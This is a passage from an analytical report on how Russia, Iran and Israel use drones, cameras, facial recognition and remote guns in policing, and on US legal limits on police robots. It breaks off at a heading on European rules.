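When the war ends, the army will need fewer drones and fewer men, and the police could take some of both. They seem more likely to get large numbers of veterans than of drones. Putin said in 2025 that more than 700,000 Russian soldiers were at the front, so fewer than a third of them could fill every vacant police post. Veterans can also make arrests, which no Russian machine can. Whether they join depends largely on pay, because a soldier who joined the police at the average wage would lose at least three-quarters of his income. He might have to accept that if arms factories were cutting jobs at the same time.

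Hiring veterans as police would also be risky. The Jamestown Foundation reports that experts predict a crime wave when soldiers come home, and some of the veterans who joined the police would be violent too. They might also be less obedient than the men they replaced. Wagner's column consisted of combat veterans who thought the leadership in Moscow had betrayed them, and a police force with 200,000 such men would be another armed body for Putin to worry about.

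Surplus drones would probably reach the police more slowly. Attack drones are useless to the police, small ones wear out or become obsolete within months, and the factories at Alabuga could switch to exports or rebuild the army's stocks. Surplus operators would be more useful. In 2026 the army trained enough FPV pilots to replace about a third of the police's net staff losses in 2025. Rosgvardia already has units for them, and a cover story in its magazine describes how it trains drone operators (Rosgvardia, 2026). A few thousand experienced pilots could let it watch crowds from the air in every large Russian city, with veterans on the ground to make arrests.

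## How far has Iran automated enforcement since the 2022 protests?

Iran, like Russia, builds attack drones under Western sanctions, but it has gone further than Russia in punishing people without sending an officer. Since the 2022 protests, Iranian police have texted women who travel by car without a headscarf and ordered some of them to hand in their cars. The authorities have also cut off critics' phones. They still rely on people to use force. In January 2026, men with rifles and machine guns put down a nationwide uprising, and there is no good evidence that they used robots or armed drones.

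### From patrol vans to text messages

On 13 September 2022 Iran's morality police, who enforced the compulsory headscarf (hijab) from vans on city streets, arrested Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, in Tehran. She died in custody three days later. The protests that followed lasted for months, and human rights groups counted more than 500 dead protesters. Many women stopped covering their hair, and the patrols largely disappeared for a while. Street arrests had become risky for the government because bystanders could film them and a crowd could gather, and enforcement by text message avoids both risks.

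The police had texted car owners warnings about veiling violations since 2020, and in April 2023 they announced that street cameras would help them find unveiled women. Amnesty International quoted a police spokesman's figures for the first two months: almost a million warnings, about 133,000 orders to take a car off the road for a set period, 2,000 confiscated cars (about one for every 500 warnings) and more than 4,000 repeat offenders referred to the courts.

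Iran later resumed street enforcement alongside the messages. In April 2024 the police launched the Noor plan, which sent officers across the country to confront unveiled women, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). A human rights organisation that the mission considers credible counted at least 618 arrests under the plan that year. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, also sent "ambassadors of kindness" to watch women in markets, in parks and on public transport.

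### How the police punish a driver

Enforcement against unveiled women in cars often begins with a report from a person. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran obtained a copy of Nazer ("observer"), an app through which police officers and civilians vetted by the state can report an unveiled woman in a vehicle. The user can enter the place, date, time and number plate. The app flags the vehicle to the police and immediately triggers a text message warning the registered owner that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. Since September 2024, users have also been able to report women in taxis, in ambulances and on public transport.

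Repeat offences bring heavier penalties. The UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes a May 2025 message telling a woman that the police had identified her without a hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to use the police website to arrange for her car to spend two weeks in a car park chosen by the police, or they would seize it. Other women had to appear in court, sometimes on the evidence of police pictures. Most of those sentenced in the second half of 2024 received fines, though some sentences included flogging.

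This work is only partly automated. When a report comes through Nazer, a person has done the watching and chosen the target, and the software just looks up a number plate and sends a text. The system saves more labor at the end, because frightened owners bring in their own cars and the police need officers and tow trucks only for those who refuse. It also gives taxi drivers a reason to police their passengers, since the warning goes to the vehicle's owner.

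Pedestrians are harder to identify because they have no number plates, but women on foot in Tehran, Mashhad and Isfahan began to receive warnings in 2025. According to information the mission judged credible, the authorities in Isfahan combined surveillance cameras with contactless card readers and IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast and record the identity of phones nearby. When a camera shows an unveiled woman, the card readers and IMSI catchers can suggest who she is.

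The results were unreliable. Some women received warnings when they had not left home. Iranian media reported that the messages gave no time, place or evidence, and that some went to fathers or husbands instead. An IMSI catcher might explain some of these errors, because it picks up every phone in range, including those in nearby flats. But nobody has published the error rate or traced the cause of a false message.

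### Facial recognition remains unproven

Iran probably has the means to identify women by their faces. The Insider reports that the Russian program FindFace has appeared in the country, and the government holds citizens' identity card photographs. It is less clear how often the police use facial recognition to enforce the dress code. The UN mission describes the use of AI to identify unveiled women in the street or in cars only as "reported", and says that a university in Tehran "reportedly" installed facial recognition software at its entrance gate in April 2024. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, referred to "the use of facial recognition technology" without that qualification, according to Al-Monitor (2025). An Associated Press report on the mission's findings, carried by AccessWDUN, says that cameras on major roads "are believed to be" part of the search for uncovered women.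 Road cameras could be used this way without facial recognition, if software or a police officer noticed the uncovered hair and then read the number plate.

In April 2025 the head of Tehran's traffic control company announced plans to add 15,000 cameras to the city's network by March 2026. War with the United States and Israel began shortly before that deadline, and there is no published confirmation that the city installed them all.

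### Cutting off a phone

The authorities also punish people by deactivating their SIM cards, which is closer to a fully remote penalty than impounding cars. According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), journalists and human rights defenders had their cards deactivated in late June 2025 without a charge or court order, apparently for criticising the government online. Without a working number, they could not use their banks or other essential services. To get their cards back, they had to delete posts, close their accounts or publish support for the government.

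Nobody has to find or restrain the target of such a penalty. After an earlier round in September 2024, victims had to report to the security agencies for interrogation before they could regain access. This reverses Lian's last-mile problem, because the targets go to the enforcers. The penalty works best on people who need a bank account and a way to speak publicly, and would do little to stop someone already willing to risk their life in the street.

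### Women ignored the warnings

Automated warnings have not made most women obey the hijab rules. Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols have largely vanished again and that uncovered hair is commonplace, though the change is uneven. According to AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026), the authorities at first enforced the rules and later eased them to keep the peace. A harsher hijab law, with prison terms of up to ten years, has been on hold since December 2024.

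Iranian officials disagree about how far to retreat from enforcing the hijab. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) describes a renewed dispute amid the war and a change of leadership. *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* (The Jerusalem Post), citing BBC Persian, reports a new "moral security" court in Tehran and morality police back on the streets. Both accounts may be accurate for different months and districts.

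Sending a million texts is cheap, but it angers far more people than patrols could arrest. Women learn that the risk is small if the police rarely follow up, but frequent follow-up requires many more officers and creates the street confrontations that the texts were supposed to avoid. Hardliners have responded by asking for more people. In October 2025 the head of the Tehran office that promotes Islamic morals announced a plan to use 80,000 trained volunteers as hijab enforcers.

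### Drones made for war

Iran's drone industry is one of the best known in the world, but it makes mostly military aircraft. Shahed Aviation Industries, which works closely with the Revolutionary Guards, designed the Shahed-136. Russia now builds that drone as the Geran-2. HESA, a state aircraft company in Isfahan province, makes the Ababil family and has also built Shaheds. Qods Aviation Industries makes the Mohajer-6, which can watch an area for hours and carry small guided bombs.

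Most Western estimates put the cost of building a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. Leaked documents from Iran's deal with Russia show a much higher sale price, about $193,000 each for an order of 6,000. Iran does not publish its output, but its army announced in January 2025 that it had received 1,000 new drones, and Iran launched roughly 1,000 at Israel in the war that June.

Inside Iran, the documented use of drones is surveillance. The UN mission found that the state flew drones over public places in Tehran and the south in April 2024 to look for unveiled women. It did not name the models or say how many flew. Small quadcopters, which Iran could buy from China or assemble itself, would suit this work better than any Shahed drone.

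On 28 September 2022, the Revolutionary Guards fired attack drones and missiles at Iranian Kurdish opposition groups in northern Iraq, whom they accused of stirring up that year's protests, and killed at least 13 people. In Iran's own Kurdish towns, the security forces used rifles and heavy machine guns. The Shahed, like Russia's Geran, is poorly suited to controlling a crowd. A Mohajer-6 could drop a bomb on protesters, but no confirmed case is known, and the government had plenty of men on the ground who were willing to shoot.

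### The crackdown of January 2026

The government also relied on people during the June 2025 war. After Israeli agents launched small explosive drones from inside Iran, the authorities set up checkpoints and urged the public to report suspicious neighbours. By August the police said they had arrested 21,000 "suspects". The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran documented several unlawful shootings at checkpoints and during raids between June and November 2025, and the dead included a three-year-old girl.

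A much larger uprising began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January 2026 the government shut down the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Police special units went out with the Revolutionary Guards, plainclothes agents and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards' command. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. The Jerusalem Post reported that Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, also received accounts of machine guns mounted on vehicles and rifles fired from elevated positions.

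The government put the death toll at 3,117. HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists in the United States, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February, including 214 members of the security forces, and was still reviewing 11,744 others. Even the government's figure is about six times the number of protesters killed in 2022.

The mission's account of these killings does not mention drones. Drones may have flown overhead to find or follow crowds, and the blackout would have helped hide them. But the injuries that doctors and investigators described came from bullets, metal pellets and beatings.

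Communications shutdowns also helped the security forces. People in one city could not learn what was happening in the next or send out pictures, and the killing escalated soon after communications went down. A shutdown is a form of automated enforcement that needs only a few engineers to cut off a whole country, but it damages the economy. Some companies reported losing up to 90% of their revenue. Shutting down the network when the government faced its most serious challenge must also have disabled much of the state's own remote enforcement, which needs the network to send warning texts, receive volunteers' reports and impose automated penalties.

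No case of a whole unit refusing orders has been confirmed, and the mission's report describes none. Individuals may well have stayed at home, fired into the air or deserted. Outsiders could easily have missed this during a blackout, and Iranian commanders had strong reasons to conceal it. Still, enough men obeyed to kill thousands of people within a few days. Many belonged to the Guards or the Basij, which select recruits for loyalty to the Islamic Republic and give them privileges they would lose if it fell, so replacing these men with machines would have removed little restraint.

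### Hunting protesters during a war

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the killings began to escalate, the United States and Israel started a new bombing campaign. It killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Mohammad Pakpour. Pakpour's predecessor had died in an Israeli strike the previous June. Ahmad Vahidi, a former interior minister, took over the Guards after Pakpour's death.

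Police work continued despite these losses. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes a 21-year-old student whom investigators summoned in March, at the height of the bombing, and accused of taking part in the killing of an official. In the north-east, security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he later appeared blindfolded in a video of a forced confession. Officers repeatedly visited the family of a woman who had posted support for the protesters from Istanbul. Human rights experts and others who spoke to Reuters called the repression the fiercest in decades.

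Cameras and phone records may have helped the authorities find such people, but the published cases rarely show how. The number of arrests is also uncertain. In mid-February one human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had detained more than 50,000 people, and that month the judiciary said it had referred 10,538 for prosecution. In September the police chief gave a total of 6,000, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). His total is lower than the judiciary's figure, so he may have left out arrests by the Guards and the intelligence services.

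The wars' effect on drone production is less clear than their effect on commanders. In June 2025 Israel bombed drone sites and killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, which operates many of their drones. But ordinary workshops can assemble drones as simple as the Shahed, and both sides have reasons to misstate the damage. Iran was still able to strike Gulf data centres with drones and missiles in 2026. Losing factories would have mattered little to the police anyway, because they did not depend on attack drones.

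Iran's police could still put officers on the streets in autumn 2026. On 16 September, the fourth anniversary of Amini's death, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses in protest. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026), which draws on videos and messages sent to the opposition broadcaster, reports that security forces deployed across those cities.

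### What sanctions do not prevent

Iran shows that a middle-income state under heavy sanctions can automate penalties. All it takes is a list of car owners, a list of phone subscribers and a way to send texts, none of which requires advanced chips. Where Iran needs more, it can turn to other sanctioned or unfriendly states. The Insider reports that Russia shared interception technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel and that China has supplied servers and ready-made algorithms. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) argues that the falling cost of running AI models is making such tools available to states with less capacity. That could help Iran replace its volunteers with software that searches camera footage, though it would not help the police seize more cars.

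The evidence on force is a weaker test of what Iran could do, because its rulers have not needed machines for it. They had men who would fire, and guns cost less than robots. If the rulers had expected those men to refuse, they might have built remote-controlled weapons, since a country that can make the Mohajer-6 drone can mount a machine gun on a vehicle and steer it by radio. Iran therefore has less motive to replace its enforcers than its record of unrest suggests, at least while the Guards and the Basij expect to lose everything if the government falls.

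## What do Israel's systems in the occupied territories show?

Israel has gone further than China, the Gulf monarchies, Russia or Iran in using armed machines for internal security, even though its soldiers mostly obey orders, as Iran's did. Its army has mounted remote-controlled guns above a refugee camp, a city checkpoint and the fence around Gaza. Israel is a democracy, but most of the Palestinians who live under these systems cannot vote for the government that operates them. The best test so far of a thinly staffed automated barrier came on 7 October 2023, when attackers broke through the Gaza fence.

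| System | Place and date | Function | Highest degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Wolf | West Bank, since about 2020 | Phone app that matches a face to an army file | Selects |
| Red Wolf | Hebron checkpoints, since 2022 | Recognises people at a turnstile | Selects |
| Smart Shooter turrets | Al-Arub and Hebron, from 2022 | Fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets | Uses force by remote control |
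| See-Shoot towers | Gaza fence, since about 2008 | Fire machine guns at people near the fence | Uses force by remote control |
| Tear-gas drones | Gaza fence, from 2018 | Drop gas on crowds | Uses force by remote control |
| Grenade drones | Inside Gaza, 2025 | Kill people in evacuated areas | Uses force by remote control |

As far as anyone has documented, a person decides to fire in every one of these cases.

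### Faces at the checkpoint

About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live in H2, the part of the West Bank city of Hebron that Israel fully controls. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes the surveillance there, based on visits in 2022 and testimonies soldiers gave to Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans. The army keeps a database called Wolf Pack with West Bank Palestinians' photographs, addresses, relatives, permits and number plates. Soldiers used to phone an operator to look someone up, often keeping that person waiting a long time.

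The Blue Wolf app replaced the phone call. A soldier photographs a face with a smartphone, and the app can tell him to detain the person, arrest them or let them go. In 2020 commanders in Hebron told soldiers to photograph as many Palestinians as possible. The app ranked units by how many faces they photographed, and commanders gave prizes to the winners. The top units apparently photographed more than 1,000 faces a week.

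Red Wolf does the same job at checkpoints. Cameras photograph each person who enters the turnstiles, and software compares the face with the army's records. If the face matches someone with permission to pass, the soldier's screen shows green before the person produces an identity card. If there is no match, a soldier can link the picture to an identity card, and after enough visits the software recognises the person without help. Amnesty warns that the system could eventually control who passes without a soldier's involvement, but soldiers' accounts describe a soldier still watching the screen. A turnstile can also hold a person in place, which no Chinese police robot can do. Checkpoints reduce Lian's last-mile problem even more than the Moscow metro does, because residents have to walk up to the enforcers to get to work or school.

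The army has not confirmed these details. It told reporters only that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The evidence for Red Wolf comes largely from one commander's testimony, which two other soldiers corroborated, and from residents' experiences.

More recent evidence comes from leaked documents. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, which relays a November 2026 investigation by *The Guardian*, reports that an army department sent 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the Gaza war. The army wanted to use Amazon's facial recognition software to find hostages and suspected militants. *The New York Times* had earlier reported that facial recognition in Gaza sometimes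 wrongly identified civilians as militants. Using Amazon's software also makes Israel dependent on a vendor that could cut off its access. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services after reports that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there.

### Guns without soldiers beside them

In the autumn of 2022 the Israeli army put two turrets on a guard tower above Al-Arub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank, and soon installed the same system in Hebron. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report, explains how the turrets work. A soldier inside a guard tower picks a target and an ammunition type and presses a button. Software tracks the target and fires only after calculating wind, distance and speed. Smart Shooter, the Israeli manufacturer,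 says the operator can lock the gun onto a particular part of a person's body.

The turrets at Al-Arub assisted soldiers but did not replace them. A 19-year-old resident described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired tear gas up and down the hill. The Hebron turret was part of a pilot programme for dispersing crowds at a checkpoint, according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. In 2022 the army would not say whether it planned to install more, and little about how the trial went has become public since.

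The army has an older, lethal system of guns on the Gaza fence called Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "See-Shoot". Lookouts, mostly young women doing their military service, watch camera feeds in control rooms and can fire a tower's machine gun at someone who approaches the fence. Thermal sensors and radar help them find targets.

Drones can reach people whom fixed guns cannot. During the mass protests at the Gaza fence in 2018, Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones, though soldiers with rifles did nearly all the killing. In the recent war, some drones carried grenades. ZNetwork's *Like a video game* quotes a soldier whose unit flew one over a neighbourhood in June 2025, a month after the army had ordered the residents to leave. Soldiers on the outskirts watched the live video and killed anyone they saw, assuming that whoever had stayed was a threat. This is one man's account of a war, but police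 also keep people out of closed areas. The task was easy to do with a machine because the unit no longer tried to tell civilians from fighters.

### Fewer casualties, or cheaper force?

The army argues mainly that the turrets keep soldiers away from stones and firebombs. It also says that they shoot more accurately than soldiers, that operators can aim at less sensitive parts of the body, and that commanders can supervise remote operators better. For the cameras in Hebron, it has cited faster responses and lower cost.

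This is partly plausible, because a soldier who is in no danger has less reason to panic. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at the Center for a New American Security, told the Associated Press that machines with better aim and no emotions could reduce violence. But better aim matters little with tear gas, which spreads to everyone nearby. Residents of Al-Arub said that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas and fired without warning. Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge-tipped bullets can also kill.

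Critics also object that governments use force more easily when it puts fewer of their soldiers at risk. Israel has a conscript army, so a dead soldier's relatives are voters, and casualties have changed policy before. A movement founded by soldiers' mothers helped bring about Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000. If remote guns let the army control the West Bank while losing fewer soldiers, Israeli voters have less reason to question how long it stays. Losing fewer soldiers then weakens the constraint that human security forces place on a government, even though no soldier has refused an order.

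Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, fears that someone could misuse or hack the turrets and that nobody would answer for it. If the army supervises the turrets as it claims, it could be easier to hold someone accountable, because a remote gun can record every shot and who fired it. But the recordings would help a victim only if the army released them or prosecuted the operator. People in the chain of command also provide a check that machines would not, because they can reveal what they saw. Much of what outsiders know about Blue Wolf and Red Wolf comes from soldiers who used them and later talked.

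The surveillance is a further grievance. Residents of H2 told Amnesty that they avoid streets near their homes because cameras and soldiers watch them there. Amnesty argues that this pressure is meant to make Palestinians leave areas that Israel wants. The army's security explanation also fits some of the facts, because Palestinians had carried out a wave of stabbings in Hebron before the army tightened the checkpoints in 2015.

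### One territory, two kinds of law

Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza in 1967. In the West Bank, a military commander issues orders that have the force of law, and military courts try Palestinians accused of breaking them. Israeli settlers in the same territory vote in Israeli elections and live largely under Israeli civil law. West Bank Palestinians can vote only for the Palestinian Authority, which has limited powers and last held a parliamentary election in 2006.

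Amnesty found that Palestinians in H2 had to pass through the checkpoints, while settlers used other roads, and that the face databases held only Palestinians. It considers the arrangement apartheid. Israel rejects that charge and says the restrictions protect its citizens from attacks.

Israel faces stronger restraints when it monitors its own citizens. In April 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, could not keep tracking the phones of coronavirus patients unless parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament passed the law, but the court restricted the tracking in 2021. Palestinians in the occupied territories can petition the same court against the army, but it usually accepts the army's arguments on security, and members of parliament don't depend on Palestinian votes from the territories.

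The division between voting citizens and Palestinians under military rule is not absolute. Israel annexed East Jerusalem and applies civil law there, but most Palestinians in the area are residents who cannot vote in national elections. The police watch the Old City through a camera network called Mabat 2000, which Amnesty says can recognise faces. Palestinian citizens of Israel can vote and have more protection than Palestinians under military rule, though Amnesty argues that they lack equal rights.

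Elections and courts may therefore slow the automation of policing among a state's voters, as they do in some other democracies, but not among the non-citizens it rules. Israel's motive also differs from a dictator's. It wants to spare its soldiers and free them for other duties, and has little reason to fear that they will side with the Palestinians. The thousands of reservists who threatened to stop serving in 2023 were protesting against a plan to weaken Israel's own courts.

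### The fence on 7 October 2023

The barrier around Gaza cost about $1 billion and combined a fence with cameras, sensors, underground walls and remote-controlled guns. The army trusted the barrier so much that it moved troops elsewhere. Rubin and Morris report in *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* that combat units once stationed in the villages near Gaza had gone to the West Bank, partly to protect settlements. This is a rare case of machines replacing enforcers, and when the machines failed on October 7, 2023, Hamas broke through.

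Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked at 6:29 a.m. under cover of thousands of rockets. Snipers shot at cameras while drones dropped explosives on communications towers and some of the gun turrets, according to the Middle East Institute. The army later counted 57 drones, 114 breaches in the fence and some 5,500 infiltrators (JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*). Similar drones cost as little as $6,500 each, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), so all 57 may have cost under $400,000. The drones' contribution is disputed. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones did little damage, which would mean snipers, explosives and surprise mattered more.

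Some of the remote guns kept working, but a few guns could stop only a small group at the fence, not thousands of people crossing at more than a hundred places. At the Yiftach outpost, other soldiers told the lookout Isabella Sanger that all five See-Shoot systems were down, but she tried them anyway, found one that responded and used it to kill attackers who were escaping from the base, according to Ynetnews' *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*. Operators elsewhere also shot some of the attackers, but hundreds more arrived within minutes.

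The systems also shared weak points. When attackers hit the regional command centre near Re'im, they destroyed its communications and the equipment that activated the fence's sensors. Troops at the Zikim base, who reported to a different command centre, could still use their radios, and they held the base at the loss of seven soldiers. Losing communications hampers human soldiers too, but they can still fire their rifles, whereas a remotely operated gun is useless without its link to the operator.

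Few soldiers backed up the machines. Only one was guarding the Nahal Oz base, which some 250 attackers overran, according to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Amir Tibon, a journalist who lived nearby, thinks 20 soldiers in each village would have changed the outcome. That would have meant about 400 soldiers for the 20 or so communities Hamas attacked. They would still have been badly outnumbered but might have held out until help came. In all, the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

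Machines were not the main cause of the failure. Lookouts had reported unusual movements near the fence, but commanders did not read them as preparations for an attack, according to Israel National News. In February 2025, the army found that it had relied too much on technological surveillance, but also that its intelligence had failed and that it had underestimated Hamas (Center for Israel Education (2025)). The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reports that engineers had designed the fence to delay intruders and raise the alarm. The army, however, came to assume that nobody could get through it.

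For a ruler who wants to replace his guards with machines, the attack is a better guide to a mutiny than to a protest, because rebel soldiers have snipers and explosive drones and protesters rarely do. Rebel soldiers also know where the cameras, antennas and command centres are.

### More soldiers and better guns

The army's first response was to send people back. Its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, proposed more troops on the border, more tanks and less holiday leave (Bob, *IDF Chief Zamir proposes sweeping reforms after October 7 failures*). Israel also moved its defences beyond its borders, into Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. Regional commanders can now mobilise troops in an extreme emergency without waiting for the General Staff, so a single failure is less likely to paralyse the whole army. In December 2026 the army announced that it had finished a trench and embankment in southern Gaza, along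 the line between the area its troops hold and the rest of the territory (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*).

Israel National News' *3 years after 10/7* (2026) reports that the army plans a more advanced version of its See-Shoot remote guns and is moving control rooms away from the border or fortifying them, though some still had no protection in October 2026. Lookouts will receive weapons training to defend themselves. In November the Defence Ministry began strengthening the fence's gates, adding openings for troops to cross quickly, and preparing defences against low-flying drones.

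Orders to keep enough people behind the machines have proved hard to carry out. After the war began, the army admitted that it had left a post at Urim, ten kilometres from Gaza, unguarded for about 12 hours with 60 lookouts inside (Ynetnews' *IDF lookout post on Gaza border was left unguarded for 12 hours*).

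## Do legal restraints keep democracies from automating policing?

Laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain have slowed the arming of police machines, but they have done much less to stop machines from watching people and picking out suspects. Most of these laws deal with searches, soldiers or personal data, and few mention robots, so courts have to work out how they apply to machines. The laws cover nearly everyone the police deal with, whereas Israel's courts and elections did little to protect Palestinians who cannot vote. The hardest test of these laws would be a machine that can arrest somebody, and no police force owns one.

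### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need no warrant to look at what any passer-by could see, and in 1986 the Supreme Court applied this to a fenced garden that officers viewed from a plane at 1,000 feet. Judges are stricter about long-term tracking. In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week of a phone's location history. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore, whose police had used planes to photograph most of the city by day so that they could trace people's movements afterwards.

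Police drones that launch on emergency calls mostly stay on the permitted side of this line, since each flight is a short look at one place. Chula Vista, California, started such a programme in 2018. When somebody calls 911, a pilot sends a drone from a rooftop and often sees the scene before the first patrol car arrives. The police department says it has closed thousands of calls without sending an officer. The drones replace a little human work, but only in cases where nobody had to be stopped. Aviation rules restricted them more than the Fourth Amendment did, because police needed an exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In 2025, the federal regulator made those exemptions much easier to get.

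The Fourth Amendment also governs force, because a shooting or an arrest counts as a seizure. Courts ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have acted the same way, and the test has no special rule for robots. On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. American police had never killed anyone with a robot before. No law specifically allowed or forbade using a robot this way, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

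The Dallas police chief said that any other option would have put his officers in grave danger. A robot makes such a killing possible, but it also weakens his argument, since officers who can stay behind a wall may be able to wait. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Tokson (2025) argues that many rules on police force assume a vulnerable and fallible human officer. He would never let a robot kill to protect itself, because it is property, and he thinks a human operator should normally direct any deadly force used to protect people. He would also limit non-deadly force, since a robot does not feel the pain, fear or confusion that can excuse an officer. Judges would have to adopt these limits, because the current test does not include them.

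### Soldiers as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Using a military robot to arrest civilians would very probably violate the Act. The Act would not apply if a city police department or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) owned the same robot, because it restricts which organisations may police, not what equipment they use.

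The Act has wide gaps even for the military. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* counts 26 statutes that allow soldiers to enforce the law in some circumstances. The most important is the Insurrection Act. The Posse Comitatus Act also doesn't cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command. Congress has separately authorised indirect military support for the police, which is now routine at the Mexican border. Surveillance drones fit easily into that category.

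Enforcement is weaker still. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* reports only a handful of known prosecutions and concludes that compliance is ordinarily "the result of military self-restraint". That depends on people who can hold back, and a fleet of drones has far fewer of them than a battalion. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore weaken the Act even if its text stayed the same.

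A case involving human troops shows how slowly the courts can work. In June 2025, after protests against ICE in Los Angeles, President Trump took command of 4,000 members of California's National Guard. Office of the Governor of California (2025), which speaks for a party to the lawsuit over the deployment, says no president had ever used the law he invoked against a governor's wishes. In September, a trial judge ruled that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025), but the ruling went on hold while the government appealed.

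On 23 October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on the separate question of whether Trump could take command of the troops, and found that he had probably acted illegally when he did so sixteen months earlier. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) welcomes the ruling because it gives presidents only limited deference in such cases, but he notes that it has little immediate effect. The deployment had ended months earlier, after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump in a related case from Illinois, so judges did constrain the president, but only after the troops had spent months on duty.

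The administration is also testing the Act's limits elsewhere. In *posse comitatus*, a series of critical articles on the technology site Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick describe how the administration declared large zones along the border "national defense areas", where soldiers may detain intruders. In September 2026 they reported on a Justice Department memo defending military arrests of migrants.

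### State laws and city votes

State laws are more specific about weapons. In North Dakota, a 2015 bill would have banned all weapons on police drones. The version that passed banned only lethal ones, which left police free to use tear gas, rubber bullets or Tasers, according to NHPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). In a 2019 committee hearing published by the North Dakota Legislature, the chairman rejected the idea that legislators had armed drones, saying they had done "just the opposite." Both sides had a point. The law banned weapons that nothing had prohibited before, but the word "lethal" could be read as permitting the rest. At the same hearing, Representative Rick Becker offered to delete the word.

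North Dakota law still forbids police to use drones with lethal weapons (Counsel Stack, *North Dakota § 29-29.4-05*, 2026). A person must remotely control any less-lethal weapon on a drone or robot, and the weapon must be unable to activate by itself (FindLaw, *North Dakota Century Code § 29-29.4-05*). Police must also have a policy naming who can authorise force. The requirement for remote control keeps an operator who could refuse an order.

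Virginia bars police from deploying armed drones. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to ban making, selling or operating armed robots, with no exemption for police, as DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024) reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that police sometimes use robots with less-lethal weapons to drive armed suspects out of barricaded buildings, according to Putman's *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Montana bill to stop anyone, including police, from arming robots, and a Rhode Island bill to keep police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones.

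A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials for military-style equipment, which includes some robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. The police department's robots were mostly for bomb disposal, and it said it had no plans to put guns on them. After a public outcry, the board reversed the policy a week later.

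EFF, a digital-rights group, says San Francisco was the first city to ban police from using deadly force by robot. It considers such a ban too narrow, because a good policy would also cover drones and stop either kind of machine from using pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. The public had objected to a robot that might kill someone, but in March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that loosened other limits. It let police use drones in vehicle pursuits and try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval from the city's Board of Supervisors.

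### Europe's rules on faces

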